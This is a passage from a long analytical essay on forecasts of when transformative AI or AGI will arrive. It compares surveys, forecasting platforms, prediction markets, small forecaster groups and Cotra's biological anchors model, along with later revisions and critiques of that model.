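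A growth threshold also misclassifies disasters caused by AI. Some respondents in the Chicago Fed study thought that rapid progress could bring mass unrest or even an existential catastrophe, either of which would lower GDP. If AI wrecked the world economy in 2035, it would not count as transformative under a growth definition.

The 96% to 98% probability that superforecasters give to arrival after 2050 is therefore a fair summary of their view of explosive growth, but a poor estimate of when AI will matter as much as steam power and factories did. A less demanding economic test is whether AI does a large share of the work.

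### From being able to do the work to doing it

In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander defines the diffusion gap as the time between when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and when it actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. He gives no 75% figure because he thinks that by then other changes would have made the idea of diffusion obsolete.

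He starts from the personal computer, which took about twenty years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. AI has spread faster so far by measures such as company revenue, so he halves the figure. The gap could be shorter because a capable AI can do much of its own installation, including connecting systems and training staff, whereas firms that bought computers needed an IT department and new software. His main reason for expecting a longer gap is regulation, which accounts for almost all the probability he gives to a gap of more than ten years.

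Superforecasters in the Chicago Fed study expect much slower change. Assuming the rapid scenario, they forecast that generative AI will assist with 33% of working hours in 2050, twenty years after the capability exists, while economists forecast 62%. The comparison is loose because those hours include manual work, but assisting with a task is also much easier than doing it.

The lag between capability and wide use can move a forecast past 2050. In the latest ESPAI round, the 50% date for HLMI was 2042, so a ten-year lag would put wide use around 2052. Adding medians is only approximate, so it is better to use the constant-hazard curve, which gives a 37% chance of arrival after 2050 with no lag. With a fixed ten-year lag, the chance that wide use comes after 2050 rises to 54%, because the capability would have to arrive by 2040 for wide use to come by 2050.

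Letting the lag vary makes only a modest difference. With a 25% chance of a two-year lag, a 25% chance of six years and a 50% chance of fifteen, which fits Alexander's two figures, the result is still 54%. Raising the fifteen-year lag to twenty makes it 61%. Most of the effect comes from forecasts whose capability median falls in the 2040s. Alexander's own median is 2034, so adding ten years gives 2044, still before 2050.

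The example combines two definitions that do not quite match. Alexander's lag starts with the automation of knowledge work, while the ESPAI date is for machines that can do every task, including building and installing more machines, so the lag after that date may well be shorter than ten years. If it were three years, the probability of a date after 2050 would be about 41%.

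## Forecasting platforms, markets and small groups of forecasters

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, lets anyone answer at any time, whereas the organisers of the surveys and tournaments chose whom to question and when. In October 2026, its users' median date for the first general AI system was November 2030, and they gave it less than a 25% chance of arriving after 2050. LEAP's experts, who had answered a few months earlier using a different definition, put the chance of arrival after 2050 at about 60%.

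### How Metaculus combines forecasts

Each Metaculus question has written criteria so that an administrator can later settle it from public facts. Users forecast a date by combining up to five weighted bell-shaped curves into one probability curve. The range for the platform's two main AI questions runs to about the end of 2199, but users can also assign probability to later dates. They can revise or withdraw a forecast at any time.

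The platform merges these curves into a "community prediction", which it describes as a median of users' forecasts weighted by recency. It excludes bots' forecasts unless a reader chooses to include them. The weighting keeps the result from depending on forecasts from 2021, but it gives the most influence to people who keep updating their forecasts about general AI, who are probably more interested in AI than those who answered once.

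Users receive scores when a question settles, and most questions settle soon enough for them to learn from the result. On yes-or-no questions that settled in 2021, the community prediction had a Brier score of 0.108, where 0 is perfect and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. That is a good record, but it comes from short-run questions. Forecasters who put too little probability on transformative AI arriving in the 2060s will not learn of the mistake until then.

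### Two checklists

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) opened in January 2020, and its *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) followed that August. Metaculus hoped to narrow the spread of expert opinion, because the middle half of the combined forecast in one earlier survey ran from 2040 to well past 2100. Each question lists four tests.

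| | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an annual chatbot contest | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to unmask the machine |
| Language and knowledge | 90% on a hard set of sentences in which the system must work out what a pronoun refers to | At least 75% in every subject of a broad set of exam questions, and 90% on average |
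| Problem-solving | The 75th percentile in the mathematics part of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages | 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems, at the first attempt |
| Games or robotics | All 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* after at most 100 hours of play | Assembling a complicated model car from instructions written for people |

One system must pass all four tests on the list and be able to explain what it is doing. It does not have to be cheap or available to buy.

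The XPT's checklist was nearly the same as Metaculus's for the first general system, but with an Atari game in place of the model car. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, treats the definitions used by Metaculus, the XPT and the forecasting group Samotsvety as the same, but only Metaculus includes robotics, and Samotsvety kept only the Turing test. If robotics is the slowest item, Metaculus users are forecasting a harder event than the XPT superforecasters were in 2022, when their median was 2060. The thirty-year gap between the two medians would then understate how differently the two groups saw AI, although some of the difference may reflect the four years of AI progress between the forecasts.

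### How the dates have moved

In 2020, Metaculus users expected general AI in about 50 years, according to 80,000 Hours. That median of around 2070 puts more than half of the probability after 2050. More recent forecasts are much earlier.

| Reading | Median for the first general AI system | Lower to upper quartile |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
| August 2025 | July 2032 | November 2027 to December 2041 |
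| October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 |
| June 2026 | February 2033 | March 2029 to June 2041 |
| October 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

The upper quartile falls before 2050 in every row, so the after-2050 probability was under 25% each time. The quartiles do not support a more precise figure because they do not show how the last 25% is distributed. The only published figure beyond the upper quartile is the probability of "after 2199 or never", which was 1.7% in February 2025 and 1.4% that August.

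The median is unstable. Between February and October 2025, it became more than three years later. Between late July and October 2026, it became almost two years earlier, starting from October 2032. The number of forecasters stayed at about 1,900 from June to October 2026, so most of this last change must come from existing users revising their forecasts, or from the greater weight given to the most recent revisions.

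Metaculus's forecast for weakly general AI has a longer history of revisions. Its median was 2050 in early 2020. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that it later fell from October 2042 to January 2026 within about a year. The question was still open after January 2026. This is only weak evidence of bad forecasting, because the forecast gave a 50% chance of a later date. But over the 11 months from July 2025 to June 2026, the median moved about 14 months later, so the expected wait grew slightly during a year of rapid progress.

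By October 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI was September 2027, and the lower quartile was 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some users may believe that an existing system meets the criteria and that Metaculus has yet to rule on it. Others have probably not updated their forecasts.

### What the tests leave out

80,000 Hours considers the criteria for general AI both too strict and too loose. They include robotics, which lags behind software, so an AI that could do most remote office work might still fail. But none of the tests involves a long project or a new scientific idea, so an AI could pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

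The longest conversation on the list takes two hours, and an interview-level programming problem takes less, whereas a job consists of months of connected work in which one mistake can spoil what follows. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 20-step task about 82% of the time, but a 500-step project less than 1% of the time, unless it notices and fixes its errors. Employers pay people partly for that ability, which neither checklist measures directly. Employers also compare costs, which are part of the ESPAI definitions but not part of the checklists.

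Metaculus users seem to expect many jobs to remain after AGI arrives. In October 2026, their median forecast for the share of American adults with a job five years after AGI was 39.7%, with a middle range of 17.7% to 55.6%. The share has been about 60% in recent years, so the median implies that about two-thirds of present employment would remain. Their median forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI was 7.4% a year, and the upper quartile was 11.6%, well below the 15% that counts as explosive. Only 28 people answered the jobs question and 35 the growth question, compared with 1,900 for the date of AGI, so these medians may not represent the wider community. Someone who holds all of these views would see less than a 25% chance that the checklist is first met after 2050, but could see a more than 50% chance that the first year of 15% growth comes after 2050.

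On Manifold, where people bet with play money, one user opened a market titled *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* The price implied a 76% chance that it is, but only seven people had traded.

### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* uses the same criteria as Metaculus and runs to 2100. It had 23 traders, and its expected date, which is an average rather than a median, was 2036.

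The real-money contracts cover shorter periods and concern only OpenAI. In early 2026, Kalshi's prices for OpenAI achieving AGI were 16% before 2027, 28% before 2028 and 48% before 2030, according to Octagon AI, which summarises markets. A Polymarket contract pays out if OpenAI or an official representative announces by 31 December 2026 that the company has created AGI. The contract had drawn 504 traders and $78,000 in bets, according to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*.

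We can infer almost nothing about 2050 from these prices, because the 52% that Kalshi's traders left after 2029 includes AGI in 2031, AGI from another company and no AGI at all. With interest at 4%, a guaranteed dollar in 24 years is worth about 39 cents today, so the price of a contract that ran to 2050 would understate the probability unless the exchange paid interest on the stake.

### Samotsvety

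Samotsvety is a small team of forecasters with an excellent record, mostly on questions about geopolitics and technology that settle within a year. In January 2023, Epoch AI asked the team for its view on AGI, and eight members gave numerical forecasts. Samotsvety (2023) defined AGI as a system that passes an adversarial Turing test against a person who has better general knowledge than 95% of people and can consult experts. To pass, the system must convince at least half of the judges that it is more human than at least a third of the human contestants. The team told its members to follow the spirit of this definition rather than the letter.

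The average forecast was a 31% chance by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100, which leaves 37% after 2050. The team also got 63% for 2050 when it combined the forecasts using the geometric mean of the odds. The choice of average matters much less here than in ESPAI because none of the eight forecasts was close to 0% or 100%.

Members with similar headline views differ in what they put after 2050.

| Forecaster | By 2050 | By 2100 | After 2050 (derived) | 2051–2100 (derived) | After 2100 or never (derived) |
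|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 75% | 78% | 25% | 3% | 22% |
| F4 | 58% | 93% | 42% | 35% | 7% |
| F9 | 44% | 67% | 56% | 23% | 33% |
| Average of all eight | 63% | 81% | 37% | 18% | 19% |

F1 thinks that if AGI does not arrive by 2050, it most probably will not arrive this century. F1 also gives a 10% to 20% chance that an irrecoverable catastrophe prevents AGI from ever arriving. F4 expects AGI this century almost regardless of what happens before 2050.

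The team's 2030 figure also depends heavily on whether China blockades or invades Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Members thought AGI by 2030 would be roughly 20% more likely without such a conflict, which would raise the estimate from 31% to about 37%.

### Safety leaders and Scott Alexander

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a gathering for people who work on threats to humanity's survival, asked attendees by what year they thought AGI had a 25% and a 50% chance of arriving. They defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone adopted it. Fifty-nine attendees agreed to share their answers. The median year for a 50% chance was 2033. For a 25% chance, which 48 of them answered, it was 2030. Several people said that including physical jobs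 made their dates later, in one case by one to three years.

The organisers did not ask for any later percentile, so the survey gives no direct figure for 2050. The latest 50% year was 2045, so no respondent put more than half the probability after 2050. Extending the median answer at a constant hazard rate would leave roughly 10% after 2050. That is probably too low, because forecasters with early medians often put substantial probability on very late dates, as Kokotajlo does.

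Scott Alexander's forecast has the same shape. For AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, he gave 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. If the rate implied by his last two dates continued, about 18% of the probability would fall after 2050. His reasons why it might arrive somewhat later than his median concern AI itself. Progress could stall, perhaps because AI cannot learn continuously on the job or because computing power runs short around 2028.

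On Astral Codex Ten, the reasons he gives for dates beyond 2045 are mostly about his own fallibility. He allows for being "fundamentally wrong about everything" and applies what he admits is a naive version of the rule that nothing ever happens. He also gives some weight to the view that AI will spread slowly, like earlier technologies, because some people he considers smart hold it. None of these reasons is an argument that AGI will take until 2060. A forecaster who reasons this way has little reason to lower the probability of late arrival when a new model beats a benchmark, but also little basis for choosing 20% over 10%.

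### Do early dates come from selection or from study?

Metaculus users, Samotsvety and the summit's attendees all expect advanced AI sooner than LEAP's experts do. People who already expect it soon may be more likely to join such groups, which would be a reason to discount their early dates. But studying the question closely may also lead people to expect it soon, and that would be a reason to give less weight to the less engaged groups.

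Selection effects are easiest to see at the summit. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to spend a career on AI safety, and researchers who worry mainly about present-day harms tend to call themselves AI ethicists and attend other events. One of the organizers agreed with a critic that the guest list favored people with a particular outlook. Definitions do not explain the summit's early dates, because its definition of AGI includes jobs that are mainly physical, which LEAP's leaves out, and this should make the summit's dates later.

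A comparison from late 2022 shows how much forecasts can depend on who makes them. Samotsvety, before its January 2023 forecast, and the superforecasters in the XPT's closing questionnaire answered questions with essentially the same definition of AGI, based on full substitution for human labor. The superforecasters' median was 13% by 2070. Samotsvety's forecasters gave 32% within 20 years and 73% by 2100, or about 52% by 2070 by linear interpolation. Both groups had strong forecasting records, so neither general skill nor wording can explain the fourfold difference.

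Samotsvety's members had spent weeks discussing a long report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on whether AI threatens humanity's survival. This suggests that study led to their early dates, but they chose to spend that time, so they may already have differed from other forecasters. Five of the eleven members who took part in 2022 had not been closely involved in effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI, before they joined the team. These five gave transformative AI a 26% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 77% chance by 2100, compared with 32% and 73% for the whole group. Involvement in the movement therefore explains little of the group's early dates, though with five people the comparison is rough.

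Repeat forecasts from the same people are the best evidence that people change their minds, rather than sorting themselves into groups. Samotsvety's forecast for late 2042 rose from 32% in 2022 to about 50% in January 2023, with nearly the same members. The team credited more time to think, experience with the latest systems, and a shift from historical base rates towards picturing AI progress year by year. It did not mention that the definition had also changed, from replacing human labor to passing a Turing test. Passing a Turing test is easier, so part of the rise reflects the new definition rather than a change of mind.

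LEAP used the same wording in summer 2025 and spring 2026. Among experts who answered both times, the share who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%, the Forecasting Research Institute reports. Selection can't explain the rise, since it compares the same experts. But the rise doesn't show that study leads people to predict early dates, because everyone on the panel had also watched AI improve for a year.

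People who have studied the subject also disagree. The XPT's superforecasters and experts argued for four months, but their forecasts barely converged. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks the published medians of prominent researchers since 2023. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who have worked on AI forecasting for years, have some of the latest dates in that comparison.

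According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, survey participants who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to forecast faster gains on benchmarks. Those forecasts can be checked within a year, and if the early-date group continues to be more accurate, there will be more reason to trust it. But people can also expect a long wait because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards human-level AI. Benchmark scores cannot settle whether they are right, which is a central disagreement between Erdil and Eli Lifland, one of Samotsvety's founders.

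Neither explanation fits Metaculus neatly. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus forecasters are unusually interested in AI, but Lifland guessed in 2022 that fewer than 20% of the platform's AI forecasters had done work equivalent to reading Carlsmith's report. He attributed this to incentives that reward quick forecasts on many questions. He was comparing Metaculus with his own team, and he offered no data.

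Suppose half of all informed people put a 15% probability on transformative AI arriving after 2050 and the other half put 65%, for an average of 40%. For a self-selected group to average 20%, people in the first half would have to be nine times as likely to take part as people in the second. Selection that strong is easy to believe of a summit on existential risk, but harder to believe of Metaculus, where people also forecast elections and wars. Some of the lean toward early arrival on Metaculus therefore probably reflects what its users have learned since 2020.

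The small groups also overlap. Lifland took part in Samotsvety's 2023 forecast and later co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, Alexander and others. Alexander now says he mostly defers to the current forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind that scenario, and prefers Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's. Their agreement on a median in the 2030s is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately.

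## Biological anchors: how much computation is needed, and when it becomes affordable

Surveys, tournaments and platforms collect people's judgments about dates. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to replace part of that judgment with a calculation. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system and when a developer could afford it. Her best guess put 54% of the probability after 2050. With other estimates of costs and progress, the model gives between about 25% and more than 80%.

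*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) measures computation in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of that year, took about 10^23 FLOP. Cotra's median estimates for training a transformative model range from 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP, a span of 13 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

To count as transformative, an AI has to speed up economic growth about tenfold, so that the world economy doubles in roughly four years. That is faster even than the 15% a year in the XPT's growth question. But the biological anchors model contains almost no economics. It gives the probability that somebody can afford the training run, which is why its probability of arrival after 2050 can be so much lower than the answers to a question about growth.

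### Six ways to count a brain's training

Cotra takes the human brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough for general intelligence. What should count as the brain's training is unclear, so she considers six hypotheses, called the biological anchors.

The lowest anchor is the computation a brain performs in a single human lifetime. A brain performs very roughly 10^15 FLOP a second, and a person takes about 10^9 seconds (32 years) to reach peak productivity, which makes 10^24 FLOP. Cotra assumes that the learning methods of 2020 are much less efficient than a child's, which raises the estimate to about 10^27. She then gives less weight to the low end, because AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, had already used about a tenth of a lifetime's computation without having a transformative effect. Her median is 10^28 FLOP.

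The evolution anchor is the highest, with a median of 10^41 FLOP. Cotra adds up the computation done by our ancestors' nervous systems since the first neurons. She assumes that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time and that each computed about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm.

Most of the weight goes to three hypotheses between these extremes. For them, Cotra starts from a neural network about as powerful as a brain and calculates how much training it would need:

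training FLOP = F × H × K · P^α.

F is the computation the network performs in one subjective second, the time in which it takes in as much information as a person does in a second. H is the effective horizon length, in subjective seconds. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and K · P^α is the number of training examples, each one horizon long, that a network of that size needs. Cotra puts F at about 10^16, ten times her figure for the brain, to allow for cruder designs, and P at about 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in a human brain.

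The horizon is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the network made it better or worse. For writing grammatical English, it may be a single word. For handling customer-service calls, it is at most the length of a call, a few minutes. For learning new skills as quickly as a person does, it could be months or years, because natural selection tested that ability about once a generation. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one subjective second to several subjective years was plausible.

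Her medium-horizon hypothesis has a median horizon of 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds. With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, which fit one of her worked examples, the network needs about 6.5 × 10^14 training examples, and the formula gives 2 × 10^35 FLOP. Her published median is 3 × 10^34, probably because she combined wide distributions for these quantities instead of multiplying their central values. The median horizon is 32 seconds in the short-horizon hypothesis and about a year in the long-horizon one, so training examples become about a thousand times longer from each hypothesis to the next.

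Cotra also listed reasons why the true horizon might be shorter than the task. People can reward each step of a long task. Developers can train a model to make short reasoning steps and then chain them together. Some long-run habits are simple enough to learn from a few examples. OpenAI's system for the strategy game Dota 2 played strongly with a horizon of about two minutes, although a typical game lasts about twenty. She thought such tactics were more likely to bring horizons down to minutes by 2030 or 2040 than in 2020.

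The sixth hypothesis, the genome anchor, keeps the brain-sized F and a horizon of years but sets P at the number of bytes in the human genome, about 7.5 × 10^8. Its median is 3 × 10^33. Cotra doubted this hypothesis because nobody, despite various attempts, had trained a model to pick up a new video game as fast as a person does. She estimated that in 2020 this would cost about $200 million with an ordinary network but only about $2 million if the genome fixed the number of parameters, and at the lower price somebody probably would have done it.

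The weights below come from Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a summary of Cotra's work, and the medians from Cotra.

| Anchor | Median FLOP to train, with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 35% together with the long horizon |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | (see short horizon) |
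| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these suffices | higher | 10% |

### From a requirement to a date

The requirement assumes 2020 algorithms, and better algorithms reduce it. It makes no difference to the result if those gains count as extra computation instead. The computation affordable in year y is then

C(y) = spending on one training run × FLOP per dollar × gain from better algorithms.

If R is the amount of computation needed for transformative AI and C(y) is the largest amount affordable in year y, the probability of arrival by year y is Pr(R ≤ C(y)). The probability of arrival after 2050 is Pr(R > C(2050)), the probability that the computation needed is still unaffordable in 2050.

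Suppose a forecaster thinks transformative AI requires between 10^28 and 10^40 FLOP, with each of the twelve factors of ten in that range equally likely to contain the requirement. If developers can afford 10^34 FLOP in 2050, six of the twelve lie above that limit, so the probability that transformative AI arrives after 2050 is 50%. If they can afford only 10^31, nine lie above it and the probability is 75%. A thousandfold error in the estimated cost of computation therefore changes the probability by 25 percentage points.

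A rough calculation with Cotra's inputs shows how she reached her result. She assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that the cost would then double roughly every two years until it reached 1% of the largest national economy. If that is the American economy and it grows at 3% a year, the spending limit in 2050 is about $500 billion. A dollar bought at most about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, and if the price halves every two and a half years, it buys 4 × 10^20 in 2050, so $500 billion buys 2 × 10^32 FLOP. If better algorithms also halve the computation required every three years from 2025, that is equivalent to about 7 × 10^34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

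That is just above the median for the medium horizon. About half of the medium-horizon weight is still out of reach, along with nearly all of the weight on the long horizon and evolution, and the 10% for "none of these". If the short and long horizons share their 35 points equally, the weight out of reach totals about 52%. This estimate treats some wide distributions as single numbers, but it is close to the published result.

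Cotra's best guess was an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. (Epoch AI gives 47% for 2050.) That leaves 54% for after 2050 or never, with 32 points between 2051 and 2100 and 22 after 2100 or never. Her median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting false precision.

She also published a conservative and an aggressive version. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists the conservative version's probabilities of transformative AI as 2% by 2036 and 60% by 2100, with a median of 2090, and the aggressive version's as 45% and 90%. Linear interpolation between those points gives about an 85% chance of arrival after 2050 in the conservative version and at most about 45% in the aggressive one. The gap between the two versions, which reflects her uncertainty about her own inputs, covers most of the range of opinion in the surveys.

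Cotra distinguished the model's output from a forecast of transformative AI. She expected its probabilities to be too high for dates a few years ahead, since data, testing or regulation could delay a system that somebody could afford to train. She expected them to be too low for dates around 2075, because researchers would probably have found an entirely different route by then. For dates 10 to 50 years ahead, she was unsure which error was larger and used the output unchanged. Her caution hardly affects the 54%, since 2050 was thirty years away, but she would have expected the 22% for "after 2100 or never" to be too high.

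### The same model with the superforecasters' inputs

Some XPT questions covered inputs to Cotra's model. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar (2023) put the median answers of the 31 or 32 superforecasters who replied into the model and left Cotra's distribution for the computation required unchanged.

| Input | Cotra | XPT superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the most expensive training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
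| Doubling time of that cost afterwards | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 (revised in 2022) | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 |
| Halving time of the price of computation | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Halving time of the requirement through better algorithms | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

The tournament's questions did not exactly match the inputs to Cotra's model. Forecasters predicted the retail price of chips, whereas Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get. They also predicted algorithmic efficiency on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, where progress is probably easier than on a transformative task. Hadshar found that correcting for the difference in algorithmic efficiency changed the model's output little.

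| Inputs | By 2050 | By 2100 | After 2050 (derived) | 2051–2100 (derived) | After 2100 or never (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guess | 46% | 78% | 54% | 32% | 22% |
| XPT superforecasters, median | 20% | 61% | 80% | 41% | 39% |
| XPT superforecasters, most aggressive | 32% | 71% | 68% | 39% | 29% |
| XPT superforecasters, most conservative | 7% | 31% | 93% | 24% | 69% |

Spending growth accounts for more of the gap than any other input Hadshar could replace. A training run that costs $35 million in 2024 and doubles in price every 8.4 years costs about $300 million in 2050, less than a thousandth of Cotra's $500 billion. The superforecasters also expect hardware prices to fall more slowly, which reduces affordable computation by roughly another factor of seven. They expect algorithms to improve faster, which offsets a factor of about 160 if nothing limits those gains.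 Together, these changes mean developers can afford about 80 times less effective computation in 2050 than Cotra projects. The probability of arrival by then falls by 26 points, or about 13 or 14 points for each factor of ten.

Cotra estimated spending by working backwards from what a company or a state would pay for a transformative system, while many of the forecasters took the current cost and added a modest multiplier. The forecasters' method has produced estimates that were too low. Epoch AI put the cost of the largest run in 2023 at $60 million, above the superforecasters' figure for 2024. If that cost grows by 34% to 91% a year, the range Epoch AI used in its Direct Approach model, it will pass $300 million between 2025 and 2029, rather than in 2050 as the superforecasters expected.

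The rerun's 80% almost exactly matches the superforecasters' answer to the Bostrom question, but this is probably a coincidence. According to Hadshar, they would be unlikely to accept the model's assumptions, above all the computation requirement, which the rerun takes from Cotra. With their inputs, the model gives 35% for transformative AI by 2070, far more than they gave when the institute asked them directly about AGI or explosive growth by that date. The rerun shows how much of the disagreement concerns costs, but it should not count as another superforecaster forecast.

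### What has happened to the inputs since 2020

In August 2022 Cotra moved her own median from 2050 to 2040, partly because of hardware. Her reference chip was out of date, and its successor was two to three times as powerful. Large companies paid a half to a third of the rental prices she had used, and they were getting about half of a chip's theoretical speed rather than the third she had assumed. Together these corrections raise FLOP per dollar about ninefold. At 13 or 14 points for each factor of ten, they alone would lower the after-2050 probability from 54% to a little over 40%. A median of 2040 with a constant hazard rate from 2022 implies about 34%, although a forecast with as much spread as hers would give a higher probability. She also became less confident that anyone would spend $1 billion on a single run by 2025, which pushes her forecast later.

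Cotra's $1 billion estimate for 2025 looks too high. Extending Epoch AI's $60 million for 2023 at the same growth rates gives $110 million to $220 million for 2025, between a ninth and a fifth of her figure. Her estimate of training computation was closer. At her original price, $1 billion would have bought about 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. Google's PaLM used 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 2022, and at the growth rate Epoch AI has measured, the largest runs would have reached about 1.2 × 10^26 by 2025. Both comparisons are extrapolations rather than measurements of particular 2025 models, but they suggest that Cotra overestimated cost by more than computation.

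She made a much larger error about algorithms, in the opposite direction. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, written in early 2026, compares her inputs with Epoch AI's data as compiled by John Crox. Her assumptions implied that effective computation, which counts both hardware and algorithms, would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it has grown 10.7-fold a year. Better algorithms contributed a factor of about 3 a year, while she had assumed about 1.3. Her growth rates for spending and hardware prices were fairly accurate.

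Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress rested mainly on a paper by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress, reasoning that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test but not for a transformative system that nobody has built. Later research found that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks, where easy gains remain, than on easy ones such as that classifier. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

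To show how much this matters for 2050, the table repeats the rough calculation above, changing only the assumption about algorithms and leaving out the ceilings that Cotra placed on algorithmic gains. It estimates how much of each anchor's weight falls on amounts of computation that would still be unaffordable in 2050.

| Assumption about algorithms | Affordable in 2050, in 2020 terms | After-2050 probability |
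|---|---|---|
| Requirement halves every three years from 2025 | 7 × 10^34 FLOP | 54% (published) |
| Requirement halves every 16 months from 2025 | 10^38 FLOP | about 30% (derived) |
| Requirement falls threefold a year from 2020 to 2030, then halves every three years | 10^39 FLOP | about 25% (derived) |

Even the unadjusted ImageNet rate would have almost halved the after-2050 probability. Using the faster growth measured since then lowers it only slightly more, because most of the remaining probability comes from the evolution anchor and the 10% assigned to "none of these". The model's after-2050 probability cannot fall below that 10%, however much costs improve.

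Other revisions have focused on the median. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version in which AI speeds up AI research, and the median moved from 2053 to 2043. Crox reran Davidson's version with Epoch AI's figures and got 2030. Neither median is much help in estimating the probability of arrival after 2050, because a model that puts a fixed weight on computing requirements nobody can meet keeps a long tail however early its median is.

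If algorithms have improved threefold a year, the largest training runs of 2025 used about 3 × 10^28 FLOP in 2020 terms, which is more than the median requirement under the human lifetime anchor. As effective computation rises without producing a transformative model, forecasters should shift weight from low requirements to higher ones. The effect is small so far, since dropping the lifetime anchor altogether would raise Cotra's 54% only to about 57%.

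### Does a brain say anything about software?

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method. He did not trust the anchors, and he expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant, just as new knowledge allowed people to build aeroplanes in 1920 that nobody could have built in 1900. He argued that if the 2020 approach would succeed only in the 2050s, people would look hard for a better one and probably find it first.

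This objection lowers the probability of arrival after 2050, which Cotra put at 54%. If an unforeseen and affordable route had a 1% chance of turning up in each year from 2020, independently of everything in the model, there would be a 74% chance that none had turned up by 2050. Cotra's 54% would then fall to 40%. By early 2026 no such route had appeared, according to Astral Codex Ten, and progress had come from the kind of scaling that Cotra described. Yudkowsky was still right that the forecast should be earlier, because the existing approach advanced faster than Cotra's inputs implied.

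Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, answered Yudkowsky in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He argued that most of the critique addressed assumptions Cotra explicitly does not make, about how transformative AI will come about and how closely the computation estimates track her overall view. In his blog post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he conceded most of the specific weaknesses critics had raised but found the method useful for setting limits on when transformative AI will arrive.

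On that reading, the model describes an expensive method that would probably work, and a cheaper method would bring transformative AI sooner. The 54% is then closer to an upper bound on the probability of arrival after 2050 than to a best estimate. But it is an upper bound only if training a large enough network would work and cost is the only obstacle.

The brain could also be a bad guide because nobody knows how many operations it performs. In Cotra's formula, the number of parameters, P, rises in proportion to the brain's computation, F, so the training requirement grows as F^1.8. If her estimate of F is ten times too low, the requirement for the three neural-network anchors is about 60 times too low. Her estimate could equally be too high. Her distributions for F and P are wide enough to cover errors of this size, so this uncertainty is a reason to keep the forecast spread out, but it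 doesn't raise or lower the probability of arrival after 2050.

*A concern about the evolutionary anchor* objects that Cotra's evolution anchor counts the computation inside animals but leaves out the computation needed to simulate their environment, which would raise the requirement. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors* uses the energy that animals consume to estimate upper bounds of 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 FLOP, somewhat below her median. Neither paper changes the forecast for 2050 much, because the anchor carries 10% of the weight and, with Cotra's inputs, nearly all of that already falls after 2050. A higher requirement would mainly move probability from the late 21st century to "after 2100 or never".

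*Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, David Roodman's April 2020 review of a draft of Cotra's report, objects mainly to what he calls its ecumenical approach. Cotra gives each hypothesis a weight and averages them, which is right if one of them is true and we don't know which. If they are rough measurements of the same quantity, the usual method gives more weight to the more precise ones and produces a much narrower curve, here somewhere near the medium-horizon estimate. The after-2050 probability would then depend almost entirely on whether affordable computation passes that one level by 2050. It would stay close to a half with Cotra's original inputs and drop to little more than the 10% for "none of these" with the growth measured since. Averaging keeps more probability after 2050 than that, and seems the safer choice given how loosely the anchors relate to one another.

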